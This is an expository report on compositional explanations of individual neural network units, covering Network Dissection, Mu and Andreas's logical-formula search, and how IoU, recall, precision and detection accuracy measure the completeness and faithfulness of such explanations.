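# Completeness and faithfulness of compositional explanations of neural network components

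## Labelling a unit with one concept, 2017

A compositional explanation is a short logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that describes what one small component of a neural network responds to. Researchers run the network on images in which people have marked concepts such as water and rivers, then search for the formula that best fits the places where the component responds. This is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. From the start, researchers have asked how much of the component's behaviour the formula accounts for (completeness) and whether the description is true (faithfulness). The approach grew out of a simpler 2017 method that always described a component with a single concept, and most of its techniques and many of its problems come from that method.

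An image-recognition network passes a picture through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, the kind that most of this work concerns, a layer typically has hundreds of channels. A channel is a small learned filter that slides across the picture and produces a number, called its activation, at every position. The activation is large where the pattern the filter has learned to detect is present, and the grid of activations for one picture is the channel's activation map. "Unit" is the general term for a component whose response is a single number. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any scalar function of the input as a unit, including a single neuron or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of neurons.

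Training adjusts all the filters together until the network's final answers are good, without specifying what each channel should respond to, so people have to work that out afterwards. One way is to gather the image patches that excite a unit most and ask people what the patches have in common. This works, but as Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, it does not scale to large networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the process in *Network Dissection*. Using images in which people had already marked thousands of objects and surfaces, their program searched for the concept whose marked area best matched the area where the unit was active.

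### The annotated images

A probing dataset is a set of annotated images used for this purpose. It is usually not the data the network was trained on. A concept is a named property, such as "water", and its annotation amounts to a mask, which is a yes/no map with a yes at every pixel that shows water.

Bau and colleagues built their probing dataset, Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), by merging five existing collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. They also automatically labelled every pixel with one of eleven colour names.

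| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Zhou and colleagues put the total at 1,197 concepts. The rows add up to more than that, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. A concept needed at least ten images to be included. Most annotations mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so the mask for "kitchen" is every pixel of every kitchen photograph. Masks also overlap. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg belongs to "cat", "leg" and "black" at once, because the merging removed words like "left" and "front" from the labels.

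### The procedure

For one channel, Network Dissection goes as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation map. This requires no training and no change to the network.
2. Pool the activations from all images and all positions, and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed: P(a > T) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations. Maps from late layers are coarse, often only around ten positions across, so the method fills in the pixels between by interpolation.
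4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels form the unit's mask.
5. Compare the unit's mask with the mask of every concept and return the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them.

Later papers describe step 2 as taking the "0.005 quantile" or "0.005 percentile", meaning the top 0.5% of the distribution, although both terms literally refer to the bottom end.

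In step 5, the program adds up the pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so an image with a large active area counts for more than one with a small active area. It also leaves out any image with no annotation in the concept's category. An image from the texture collection, for example, may well show a dog that nobody marked, and counting the unit's activity there as an error would wrongly lower the score for the label "dog".

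The threshold fixes the unit's mask at roughly 0.5% of all pixels, however widely the unit responds. IoU can never exceed the smaller mask's area divided by the larger one's, so a concept that fills 5% of the pixels can score at most about 0.1, even if the unit fires nowhere else. This partly explains why the scores in this literature look so low. Even the matches that Bau, Zhou and colleagues showcase on the project page of *Network Dissection* include a house unit at 0.142, a dog unit at 0.216 and a train unit at 0.293.

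### What counted as an interpretable unit

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is arbitrary, and they say that moving it changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. To score a whole layer, they counted "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer matches, so twenty dog units count as one. Deeper architectures had more unique detectors (ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet), and networks trained to recognise scenes had more than those trained to recognise objects.

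Bau and colleagues then tested whether single units deserve labels at all. An earlier result had suggested that a random mixture of units is as interpretable as any one of them, in which case a label on a single unit would mean little. They took the 256 units, or channels, in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, and applied a random rotation, which turns each unit into a weighted sum of all 256. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. So individual units match human concepts far better than arbitrary directions do, at least in that layer, and a network's accuracy does not depend on this match.

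Human raters checked the labels by looking at fifteen images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and judging whether a phrase described most of the patches. Bau and colleagues kept only units for which a human-written description had already passed such a check. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, and Bau and colleagues attribute the low rate for automatic labels to Broden having too few colours and textures to describe what early layers detect. Some disagreements look more like differences of wording, such as when the program returned "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". But if a unit responds to something absent from Broden, the method cannot identify it and scores the unit as uninterpretable.

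Three years later, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) revised the method. It kept the top 1% of activations instead of 0.5%, and replaced the hand-made annotations with a segmentation model, a second network that marks 1,825 concepts in any image. One of its examples shows that a unit can trace an object's outline badly and still carry a good deal of information about whether the object is in the picture. The network was a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, which included "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane". Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer nonetheless matched airplanes, with an IoU of only 0.09. On images from another dataset, a simple cut-off on the unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

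### Four scores and their names

IoU combines two kinds of mismatch into one number, and most of the later argument depends on separating them. A denotes the unit's mask and C the label's.

- Recall is |A ∩ C| / |A|, the share of the unit's activity that the label covers.
- Precision is |A ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the label's area where the unit is active.
- F1 is 2|A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|), the harmonic mean of recall and precision.
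- IoU is |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

Suppose the unit is active on 100 pixels, the label covers 150, and they share 60. Recall is 60/100 = 0.60, precision is 60/150 = 0.40, and F1 is 120/250 = 0.48. The two masks together cover 100 + 150 − 60 = 190 pixels, so IoU is 60/190, or about 0.32. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that F1 always equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank any set of labels in the same order, and a search gives the same result whichever one it maximises.

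Now compare that label with two others for the same 100 active pixels.

| Label's area | Shared pixels | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 316 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The 32-pixel label is far too narrow and the 316-pixel label is far too broad, yet they have about the same IoU. Determining whether an explanation is too narrow or too broad requires looking at recall and precision separately.

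Two papers use "detection accuracy" for different measures, so their scores under that name are not comparable. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) define it as the share, among images that contain the concept, in which the unit's activity overlaps the concept at all. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, take the term from the 2021 paper but use it for precision. They call recall "activation coverage" and the 2021 image-level score "samples coverage".

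Papers also differ on which quantity they call "recall" and which they call "precision". Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to two ways of framing the task. In what they call simulation, the unit's activity is the truth and the label is a prediction of it, which gives the definitions above. In what they call classification, the concept is the truth and the unit is a detector for it, so precision is the share of the unit's activity that falls on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the unit detects. Both framings are valid, and F1 and IoU are the same under either. This report always uses the simulation definitions, even when discussing papers that use the terms differently.

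The 0.04 threshold looks lenient when recall and precision are considered separately. An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077, so if recall and precision are equal, a unit could count as a detector with a label that covers only about 8% of its strongest activity. Typical labels do somewhat better. For the last layer of ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, La Rosa and colleagues report that single-concept labels had an average IoU of 0.05, recall of 0.14 and precision of 0.15, with a wide spread between units. On average, the best single concept missed about six sevenths of a unit's strongest activity.

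### Complete, and faithful

That shortfall in recall is the narrowest kind of incompleteness, in which the label misses part of what the unit does within one activation range, the interval of values that an explanation is supposed to account for. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives the general form, in which the unit's mask contains every position whose activation lies between a lower limit τ₁ and an upper limit τ₂. Network Dissection sets τ₁ to the threshold T and has no upper limit. A label with a recall of 1 is complete for that range.

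The label may still leave out what the unit does below the threshold, which discards 99.5% of the unit's activations before the comparison begins. A unit that fires most strongly for one concept may respond moderately and consistently to another. For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues object that explanations of the highest activations lack completeness. An explanation that is complete across all ranges would also account for the weak and moderate responses.

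Even perfect labels for every unit in a layer would not explain the layer as a whole. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the concepts needed to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, and Broden alone lists 1,197 concepts. Presumably many concepts are represented by combinations of channels, and labelling channels one at a time will not find these. The 512 channels of the VGG-16 layer that Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined matched 93 distinct concepts between them (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours). This counts only the concepts that single units match, so it is weak evidence of what the layer can represent.

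Faithfulness is separate from all of these. A label that covers every pixel of every image is complete in every activation range, but it is false nearly everywhere as a description of when the unit fires. The 32-pixel label in the table has the opposite problem, since it is true where it applies but badly incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues hold that a good explanation should tell the reader which inputs make the unit fire strongly and which do not, so the places where the unit is inactive matter as much as the places where it is active. Precision captures some of this, but an evaluation can easily leave it out, as their raters-and-patches example shows. People who see only a unit's most active patches are measuring recall and cannot notice the dogs that failed to activate a "dog" unit.

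Even high precision would show only that the unit's mask and the concept's area coincide in one set of photographs. La Rosa and Gilpin claim only this "spatial alignment" for the whole family of methods. A unit whose mask coincides with airplanes might be responding to the sky around them, or it might detect airplanes well but have no influence on the network's answer. Overlap scores can't settle either question, which would require an intervention such as editing the picture or switching the unit off.

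Researchers first addressed a more basic limitation, the restriction to a single concept. If a unit responds to several concepts, the search returns only the one that overlaps best. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found a unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring", though it responds to sports fields in general.

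## Describing a unit with a logical formula, 2020

Mu and Andreas kept the main steps of Network Dissection but let the search join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For the "bullring" unit, the search could return a formula that covered several kinds of sports field. They tried the method on a network that recognises scenes and one that compares sentences. For each, they asked what kinds of formula the units would get, and whether the units with the best-fitting formulas were active when the network was right.

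### From concepts to formulas

Two rules define the set of possible formulas.

1. Every concept is a formula.
2. Joining formulas with a permitted operator gives another formula.

"Water", "river" and "blue" are formulas by the first rule, so "water OR river" and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" are formulas by the second. The program computes each formula's mask pixel by pixel from the masks of its concepts, using 1 for a pixel inside a mask and 0 for a pixel outside it. A pixel marked "river" and "green" has water = 0, river = 1 and blue = 0, so it belongs to the mask of the longer formula because (0 OR 1) AND NOT 0 equals 1. A pixel marked "river" and "blue" is outside that mask because (0 OR 1) AND NOT 1 equals 0.

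The explanation of a unit is the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the unit's mask. If formulas can contain only one concept, this is the same as Network Dissection.

The second rule allows formulas of any length, so nobody can try them all. Mu and Andreas set a maximum length, ten concepts in most of the image analysis, and used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each step and extends each by one concept. Adding one concept at a time never produces some formulas that the rules allow, such as "(sofa AND living room) OR (pillow AND bedroom)", which joins two compound formulas. Beam search can also miss the best formula among those that can be built one concept at a time. La Rosa and Gilpin later found that this happens for 10–40% of explanations when concepts overlap.

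The IoU objective also determines how closely a concept must match the unit's activity to enter a formula. A formula's current IoU is I/U, where I is the number of pixels its mask shares with the unit's active area and U is the number of pixels in either. Adding a concept with OR enlarges the formula's mask. If the added area contains i pixels where the unit is active and e where it is inactive, the new IoU is (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher than before whenever i/e > I/U. At an IoU of 0.10, OR therefore raises the score if the unit is active on more than about 9% of the added area.

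AND NOT does the reverse, removing area from the formula's mask. At the same IoU of 0.10, it raises the score if the unit is active on less than about 9% of the area removed. A typical unit in the image experiments is active on 0.5% of all pixels. Neither operator therefore means quite what it would in an ordinary English description. OR can add a concept even if the unit is inactive on nine tenths of the concept's area, and AND NOT can exclude a concept on which the unit is active ten times as often as it is on average.

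### The sports-field unit

For images, Mu and Andreas examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They probed the units with images from ADE20k, which is part of Broden and has 1,105 concepts divided into scenes, objects, parts and colours. They made the units' masks the same way Network Dissection did.

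Longer formulas match unit 106 more closely. Its best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. With three concepts, the formula becomes "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" and the IoU rises to 0.12. With ten, the search also adds a batter's box, a baseball stadium, a baseball field, a tennis court and a badminton court, then excludes football fields and railings, and the IoU reaches 0.17. The single label was badly incomplete and misleading, because most people who read "bullring" would not expect the unit to fire at a tennis court.

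Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields. The general claim seems well supported, since eight different playing areas all improved the score. The exception is less well supported, because at an IoU of about 0.17, excluding football fields raises the IoU if the unit is active on less than roughly 14% of the excluded area. The unit may therefore still respond to football fields, but less than to the others. An IoU of 0.17 corresponds to an F1 of 0.29, so the two masks differ a lot even for this formula, which is one of the paper's showcase examples.

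### A network that compares sentences

The second network performed natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier researchers had found that such networks often rely on shallow cues in the training data, such as single words that tend to go with one answer. Mu and Andreas wanted to see whether their formulas would reveal this reliance. The known flaws in the datasets are useful for this purpose because researchers can check the formulas against them, although one NeurIPS reviewer of the paper thought inference a problematic choice because the datasets are not well built.

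The network reads each sentence in both directions and turns it into 512 numbers. It joins the two sets of numbers, their differences and their products into a list of 2,048 numbers, then passes this list through two layers of 1,024 units to produce an answer. Mu and Andreas examined the second of these layers, using 10,000 sentence pairs from the validation set of SNLI, the dataset the network was trained on.

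- An input is a whole sentence pair, so a mask is a list of pairs and has no positions within a sentence.
- The concepts are the 2,000 most common words and a set of part-of-speech tags, each in two versions, one for the premise and one for the hypothesis. Four more concepts mark pairs whose sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words.
- An extra operator, NEIGHBORS, replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in GloVe, a standard table that places words with similar uses near each other. One unit's formula begins with NEIGHBORS applied to "couch" in the hypothesis.
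- A unit counts as active whenever its output is above zero, however weakly it fires.

Mu and Andreas kept only units that were active on at least 500 of the 10,000 pairs, because many never fired. Their appendix lists the remaining units in numerical order, and fewer than 30 of the first 391 pass the filter. At that rate, the results for language are based on fewer than 100 of the 1,024 units.

Unit 870 is typical. Its five-concept formula starts with pairs where "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis. It then adds pairs with "eating" in the hypothesis, drops those with "woman" in the premise, and adds those with "dancing" in the hypothesis. The formula's IoU is 0.123. The unit's weights on the final answer favour "contradiction" (0.040) and count against "entailment" (−0.046). One pair that activates it strongly has a man working with flowers in the premise and women doing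 so in the hypothesis. The network correctly predicts "contradiction", but a mismatch of gender words is a poor general test for contradiction, because a hypothesis about a woman can be compatible with a premise that mentions a man.

Another of the unit's strongest examples does not satisfy the formula. Its premise is about "a guy", so the concept for "man" in the premise does not apply, and its hypothesis is about a woman. The unit probably responds to more male words than the formula's five concepts cover. Mu and Andreas describe the unit as "gender-sensitive", which fits both examples better than the formula does, but this is their own interpretation and has no IoU.

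Other units match cues that researchers already knew. Unit 15 fires for hypotheses with words such as "sleeping", "sitting" and "eating", and pushes towards "contradiction". Earlier work had found that "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in this dataset, and unit 39 responds to "nobody". Unit 99 fires when the two sentences share most of their words, and pushes towards "entailment". These matches are good evidence that the method can find real behaviours of a network. Mu and Andreas also used some of the formulas to write sentences and edit pictures that the networks misclassified.

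Of Mu and Andreas's four main language examples, unit 473 has the highest IoU, 0.586, but the least informative formula. The formula covers pairs with a noun in the premise, except those with "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis, so it is probably true of nearly every pair. Mu and Andreas mark this unit "unclear". A formula that is true of every pair has an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the unit fires, so a unit that fires on 60% of pairs gets 0.6 from a formula with no content. The image experiment avoids this problem because its threshold limits every unit to the same small share of pixels.

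### Sorting the image units by hand

A formula with several concepts can describe one general pattern or several unrelated ones, and IoU does not distinguish the two. To find out how common each was, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 of the 512 image units, together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they fire for at least some unrelated concepts. They divided the meaningful units into three kinds.

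| Judgement | Units | Share of the 128 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, with related words | 50 | 39% | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
| Abstraction, visual only | 28 | 22% | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| Specialisation | 10 | 8% | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

An abstraction is a general pattern that covers all the concepts in the formula. Sometimes the pattern is clear from the concept names, as with vineyards, orchards and corn fields, but it may be clear only from the images. The names "cradle", "bus" and "fire escape" have little in common, but Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that the unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A specialisation narrows a concept with AND NOT, as in the formula for a unit that detects water that is not blue.

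The visual abstractions make the formula awkward to use as the explanation, because a person had to supply the useful description, "vertical rails", after looking at the pictures. Similarly, unit 32's single-concept label is "red" (IoU 0.045), which agrees with the human verdict of "red things". The ten-concept formula scores higher (0.069), but it consists of fire stations, bullrings, boxing rings, telephone booths and the like, and no longer includes "red".

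These judgements are quite subjective. Mu and Andreas report no written criteria and no agreement rate between raters, but their appendix classifies units 0 to 39, which they say they did not cherry-pick. By my count of the appendix headings, 15 are abstractions with related words, 12 are visual only and 13 are polysemantic. The polysemantic share is close to the overall rate, but several of the 40 units could have been classified differently.

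Units 3 and 17 show the problem most clearly. Their formulas begin with the same five concepts in a different order: auditorium, conference centre, cinema, theatre and silver screen. Yet unit 3 is classed as "screens", an abstraction with related words, and unit 17 as "flat areas", a visual abstraction. Since the formulas hardly differ, the difference must come from the pictures. Unit 34 is classed as polysemantic ("beds and shelves"), but its three-concept formula lists a child's room, a dorm room and a youth hostel, which another person might well call sleeping quarters. The three-concept formula for unit 19, "(bakery shop OR case) AND NOT supermarket", has the form of a specialisation but is classed as an abstraction.

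Apart from any error in the judgement itself, a sample of 128 leaves a margin of about eight percentage points on the 31%. The figure may be too high because one unrelated concept out of ten is enough to make a unit polysemantic, and OR can bring in concepts on which the unit is mostly inactive. The count may therefore include units that respond mainly to related concepts, with a few incidental matches. The figure may also be too low, because it ignores everything below the top 0.5% of activations. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units in 2023 and required the labels to be related across all activation ranges, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic. They warn in a footnote that this evaluation is subjective and that the numbers are only an indication.

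A reviewer of Mu and Andreas also asked how many units share an explanation. With single concepts, many do ("pool table" is the label for 15 units), and only 42% of labels belong to just one unit. With three concepts, 97% of formulas belong to just one unit, and with ten, no two units share a formula. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units are much more specialised than single labels suggest. This is weak evidence, because there are so many possible ten-concept formulas that even two units that do nearly the same thing would rarely get identical ones.

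### Explainability and accuracy

Mu and Andreas next asked whether units that fit their formulas well help the network answer correctly. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated the unit and compared this accuracy with the unit's IoU.

In the image network the correlation was positive (r = 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts), so the network tended to be more accurate when a well-explained unit was active. IoU accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units. In the sentence network the correlation was negative and stronger (r = −0.60, with formulas of up to three concepts), so the network tended to be wrong more often when a well-explained unit was active.

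The correlations most likely have opposite signs because of the choice of concepts. The image concepts include scenes and objects, which are relevant to recognising scenes, and some, such as "corridor", are practically answers to the network's task. A unit that closely matches them has probably learned something useful. But the concepts for sentences are mostly individual words, and a simple rule about which words appear can't determine whether one sentence contradicts another. If such a rule describes a unit well, the unit is probably relying on a spurious cue. Mu and Andreas found that the negative correlation was strongest when they allowed only short formulas, which fits this explanation because short formulas can express only the simplest rules.

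So a high IoU means that a unit resembles something the concepts can express, which may be good or bad for accuracy. If the sentence experiment had included a concept for "the two sentences describe incompatible actions", a unit that closely matched it would presumably be active on pairs that the network classifies accurately, and the correlation might have been positive.

Neither correlation shows that the units cause the right or wrong answers. A photograph with one large, clearly visible object may be easy to classify and easy to match with a formula, even if the unit contributes nothing to the classification. In the sentence result, IoU also depends partly on how often a unit fires, and the correlation does not correct for this. One reviewer of Mu and Andreas asked whether the weak correlation in the image network meant that single units matter little for accuracy or that the formulas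 were not good enough, a question that can't be settled with these correlations.

Later work on a different kind of network also suggests that explainability and accuracy do not always change together. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to networks whose inputs are graphs, which are points joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. They found that networks became harder to interpret with longer training, even after performance had levelled off. In a network that sorted graphs of film data into action and romance, formulas that used only the number of links at each point got a perfect score on a variant of IoU for many units. One of these units fired at points with no more than seven links and was a strong indicator of action. Xuanyuan and colleagues think the units in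 their networks were easier to explain than those in image and language networks because their networks had at most three layers.

### What remained unexplained

In the image network, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with ten. The higher figure corresponds to an F1 of 0.18. If recall and precision are equal, the formula misses about 82% of the unit's strongest activity. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that considerable behaviour remains unexplained and suggest three possible reasons.

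The first is noise. Some of a unit's activity may follow no pattern that a formula could describe. The second is that the unit makes mistakes. A unit for sports fields may sometimes fire at a lawn, which would lower the score of a formula that correctly describes what the unit usually detects. The third is that the unit detects something absent from Broden, as the vertical-rails unit does. The formula then lists substitutes for the missing concept, and with a better set of concepts the search might find a short and accurate description.

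More concepts would raise the IoU only in the third case, but a low IoU alone does not show which of the three cases applies. The vertical-rails unit shows that missing concepts are one cause, but not how common it is. The 2020 newsletter issue *How to make explanations of neurons compositional* describes missing concepts as the method's main limitation, along with the large amount of detailed human labelling it needs. Part of the shortfall may also come from the method, since beam search can miss better formulas and the coarse activation maps rarely follow an object's outline.

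The formulas also received little independent checking. One reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper wanted experiments with end users, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) says it is unfortunate that they did not validate the "groundedness" of the explanations, which broadly means testing them on people or against the network's behaviour. Mu and Andreas caution that a formula is not causal proof that a network encodes a concept, and that the lack of a formula doesn't prove that the network does not encode it. The second caution matters most when someone is checking a network for bias, they add, because a bias that nobody has annotated cannot appear in any explanation.

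## How formula length raises the score and costs readability, from 2020

Allowing ten concepts per formula instead of one raised the average IoU of Mu and Andreas's image units by 68%, to 0.099, but further concepts added little. The sentence network's scores kept rising past 30 concepts.

Raising the limit on formula length can't lower the best available score, because a search that allows ten concepts can still return a formula with one. It is harder to tell how much of the increase in score reflects a reader's better understanding of what the unit does, and the way IoU is calculated gives some reason for doubt.

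### When another concept raises the score

Adding an OR term to a formula raises its IoU whenever the ratio of active to inactive pixels the term adds is greater than the current IoU. Equivalently, the unit must be active on more than IoU / (1 + IoU) of the added pixels. At an IoU of 0.06, roughly the average for single concepts, this threshold is 5.7%, so a term raises the score even if the unit is inactive on 94% of the pixels it adds. Such a term is still related to the unit's activity, since 5.7% is about eleven times the share of all pixels on which a typical image unit is active on average. The threshold rises with the formula's IoU.

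The break-even point is half the formula's F1, or |A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|). The formula's precision has the same numerator but a smaller denominator, |C|, so it is always above the break-even point. An OR term that falls between the two lowers the formula's precision but still raises its IoU.

The same break-even point applies in reverse to AND and AND NOT, which remove pixels from the formula's mask. Removing pixels cannot raise recall and adding them cannot lower it, but either change can raise or lower precision. The table shows three changes to the label from the earlier example, where the unit has 100 active pixels and the label covers 150.

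| Change to the label | Area | Shared pixels | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| OR adds 100 pixels, 30 of them active | 250 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| AND keeps 60 pixels, 45 of them active | 60 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| AND NOT removes 50 pixels, 10 of them active | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

All three changes raise the IoU, but one makes the description much broader and another makes it much narrower. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the description 

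became broader or narrower.

### What the gain consists of

La Rosa and colleagues report average recall and precision for single concepts and for three-concept formulas, both for the highest 0.5% of activations.

| Network | IoU, one to three concepts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| AlexNet | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
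| DenseNet-161 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.12 |

IoU improves in every row, but recall and precision change much less consistently, and in AlexNet both get slightly worse. Average IoU can rise while average recall and precision fall because IoU is low whenever recall and precision are far apart. For example, a label with a recall of 0.28 and a precision of 0.02 has an IoU of about 0.02, as does a label with those values swapped. Two labels that each have a recall and precision of 0.15 have the same averages, but each has an IoU of about 0.08.

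Something like this seems to have happened in the first ResNet-18. The standard deviation across units fell from 0.17 to 0.10 for recall and from 0.15 to 0.10 for precision, so the longer formulas probably helped most where the single label was much too narrow or much too broad. Average completeness barely improved, though, since the average three-concept formula misses 85% of a unit's strongest activity and the average single concept misses 86%. La Rosa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU to a "degenerate effect" of longer formulas.

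### Counting images instead of pixels

IoU also doesn't measure how a unit's activity is spread over images. Suppose sixteen photographs carry the whole-image label "tennis court". One unit fires on a sixteenth of each photograph, and another fires on all of one photograph and none of the other fifteen. Both are active on about 6% of the label's area, so adding the term to a formula with an IoU of 0.06 would raise the score for either unit, although only the first reliably responds to tennis courts.

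Detection accuracy, the image-level score that Makinwa and colleagues proposed in 2021, separates these cases. It counts an image if there is any overlap within it, so the first unit gets 100% and the second 6%. Makinwa and colleagues wanted a score other than the one the search maximises, because longer formulas almost automatically get a higher IoU.

They compared each unit's best single concept with its three-concept formula, using ADE20k and the last layers of four networks. The three-concept formula had a higher IoU for at least 99.8% of units in every network. The single concept had higher detection accuracy for 54–56% of units in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and for 38% in AlexNet. When they extended the ResNet-18 formulas to ten concepts, average detection accuracy generally fell as IoU rose.

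Detection accuracy falls when an OR term adds images in which the unit detects the concept at a lower rate than before. Suppose a formula holds in 100 images and the unit detects it in 60. An OR term adds 50 images, and the unit detects the new concept in 20 of them. Detection accuracy drops from 60% to 80/150, or 53%. If the new concept occurs only in images the formula didn't already cover, adding it raises detection accuracy only if the unit detects it at a rate above the current accuracy. This is much harder than passing IoU's break-even point.

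But detection accuracy doesn't count activity that the formula misses. If a label occurs in five images and the unit fires on it in all five, the score is 100%, even if nearly all the unit's activity is elsewhere. Part of the apparent penalty on long formulas therefore comes from leaving out recall, the main thing that OR can improve. The score is useful for checking whether a unit responds consistently to a concept, but a high score doesn't mean the explanation is complete.

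Makinwa and colleagues also compared both scores with the network's accuracy on images where a unit fires and its three-concept formula is present. The network's accuracy correlated with detection accuracy at r = 0.49 and with IoU at only 0.12. They take this to mean that detection accuracy better reflects how concepts contribute to correct predictions. The stronger correlation might also reflect how easy the images are, since a large, clear tennis court is easy for the network to classify and easy for a unit's activity to overlap.

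Makinwa and colleagues then used detection accuracy inside the search in two ways. In the first, they used it to choose among the ten formulas in the beam. This left 438 of the 512 ResNet-18 units with a single concept, and the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36. They concluded that detection accuracy should not be used to choose the formula. In the second, they still chose the formula by IoU but stopped the search once detection accuracy no longer improved. This removed the need to set a maximum length, and 245 units kept one concept while the rest got more.

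Makinwa and colleagues inspected those 245 single concepts and judged that 179 summed up what the longer formula had listed. For the other 66, the longer formula had merely failed to raise the score. The rule favours the shorter formula after even a tiny drop in score, so they suggest adding a tolerance.

### New operators and broader concepts

A formula may also be long because the operators are poorly suited to the unit. Harth's 2022 extension of the search adds two operators that describe where things are in a picture and one that enlarges a concept's mask. Harth studied the same 512 units as Mu and Andreas, but reduced the annotations to the 7 × 7 grid of the activation maps instead of enlarging the maps.

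- "A WITH B" keeps the area of A in images that contain B anywhere.
- "A CLOSE TO B" keeps the cells of A that have B within about two cells.
- "EXPAND(A)" adds any cell that touches at least three cells of A.

Harth also found that the standard search relies heavily on scene labels, which cover the whole image. Scenes made up 58% of the concepts in its three-concept formulas, although the units typically fired on small parts of an image, if at all. Harth's alternative score therefore subtracts three quarters of the overlap expected by chance within each image. If a unit is active on 14 of an image's 49 cells and the formula covers 21, they would share 14 × 21/49 = 6 cells by chance. If they actually share 7, the formula gets credit for 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5. A scene label covers all 49 cells, so its overlap equals the overlap expected by chance, and it gets credit for only a quarter of it.

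Changing the score removed scene labels from more formulas than changing the operators did. With the standard operators and IoU, 52 of the 512 formulas contained no scene label. The new operators alone raised this to 120, the new score alone to 331, and the two together to 398. The new operators improved the fit under both scores, but Harth still calls the accuracy poor.

To find out what was missing, Harth had two people study four units, two each. They practised for 40 minutes per unit, then drew where they expected the unit to fire in 60 new images. They beat the search on all four units, by about 27% on average. One unit fired at seats within reach of a surface, so it usually fired at a chair beside an end table but often not at a chair alone. CLOSE TO should in principle help describe that pattern, but the search did not use it for this unit. Another unit seemed to respond to the front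 left pocket of a pool table and to rectangles on the face of objects. Describing the first pattern would need an operator for "left of", and describing the second would need annotations of shapes.

Missing operators and missing concepts both contribute to the shortfall, at least in these few units. People who studied the unit directly and could describe it in any words they liked predicted it only 27% better than the formula did. Much of the shortfall may therefore be hard to fix with any short description.

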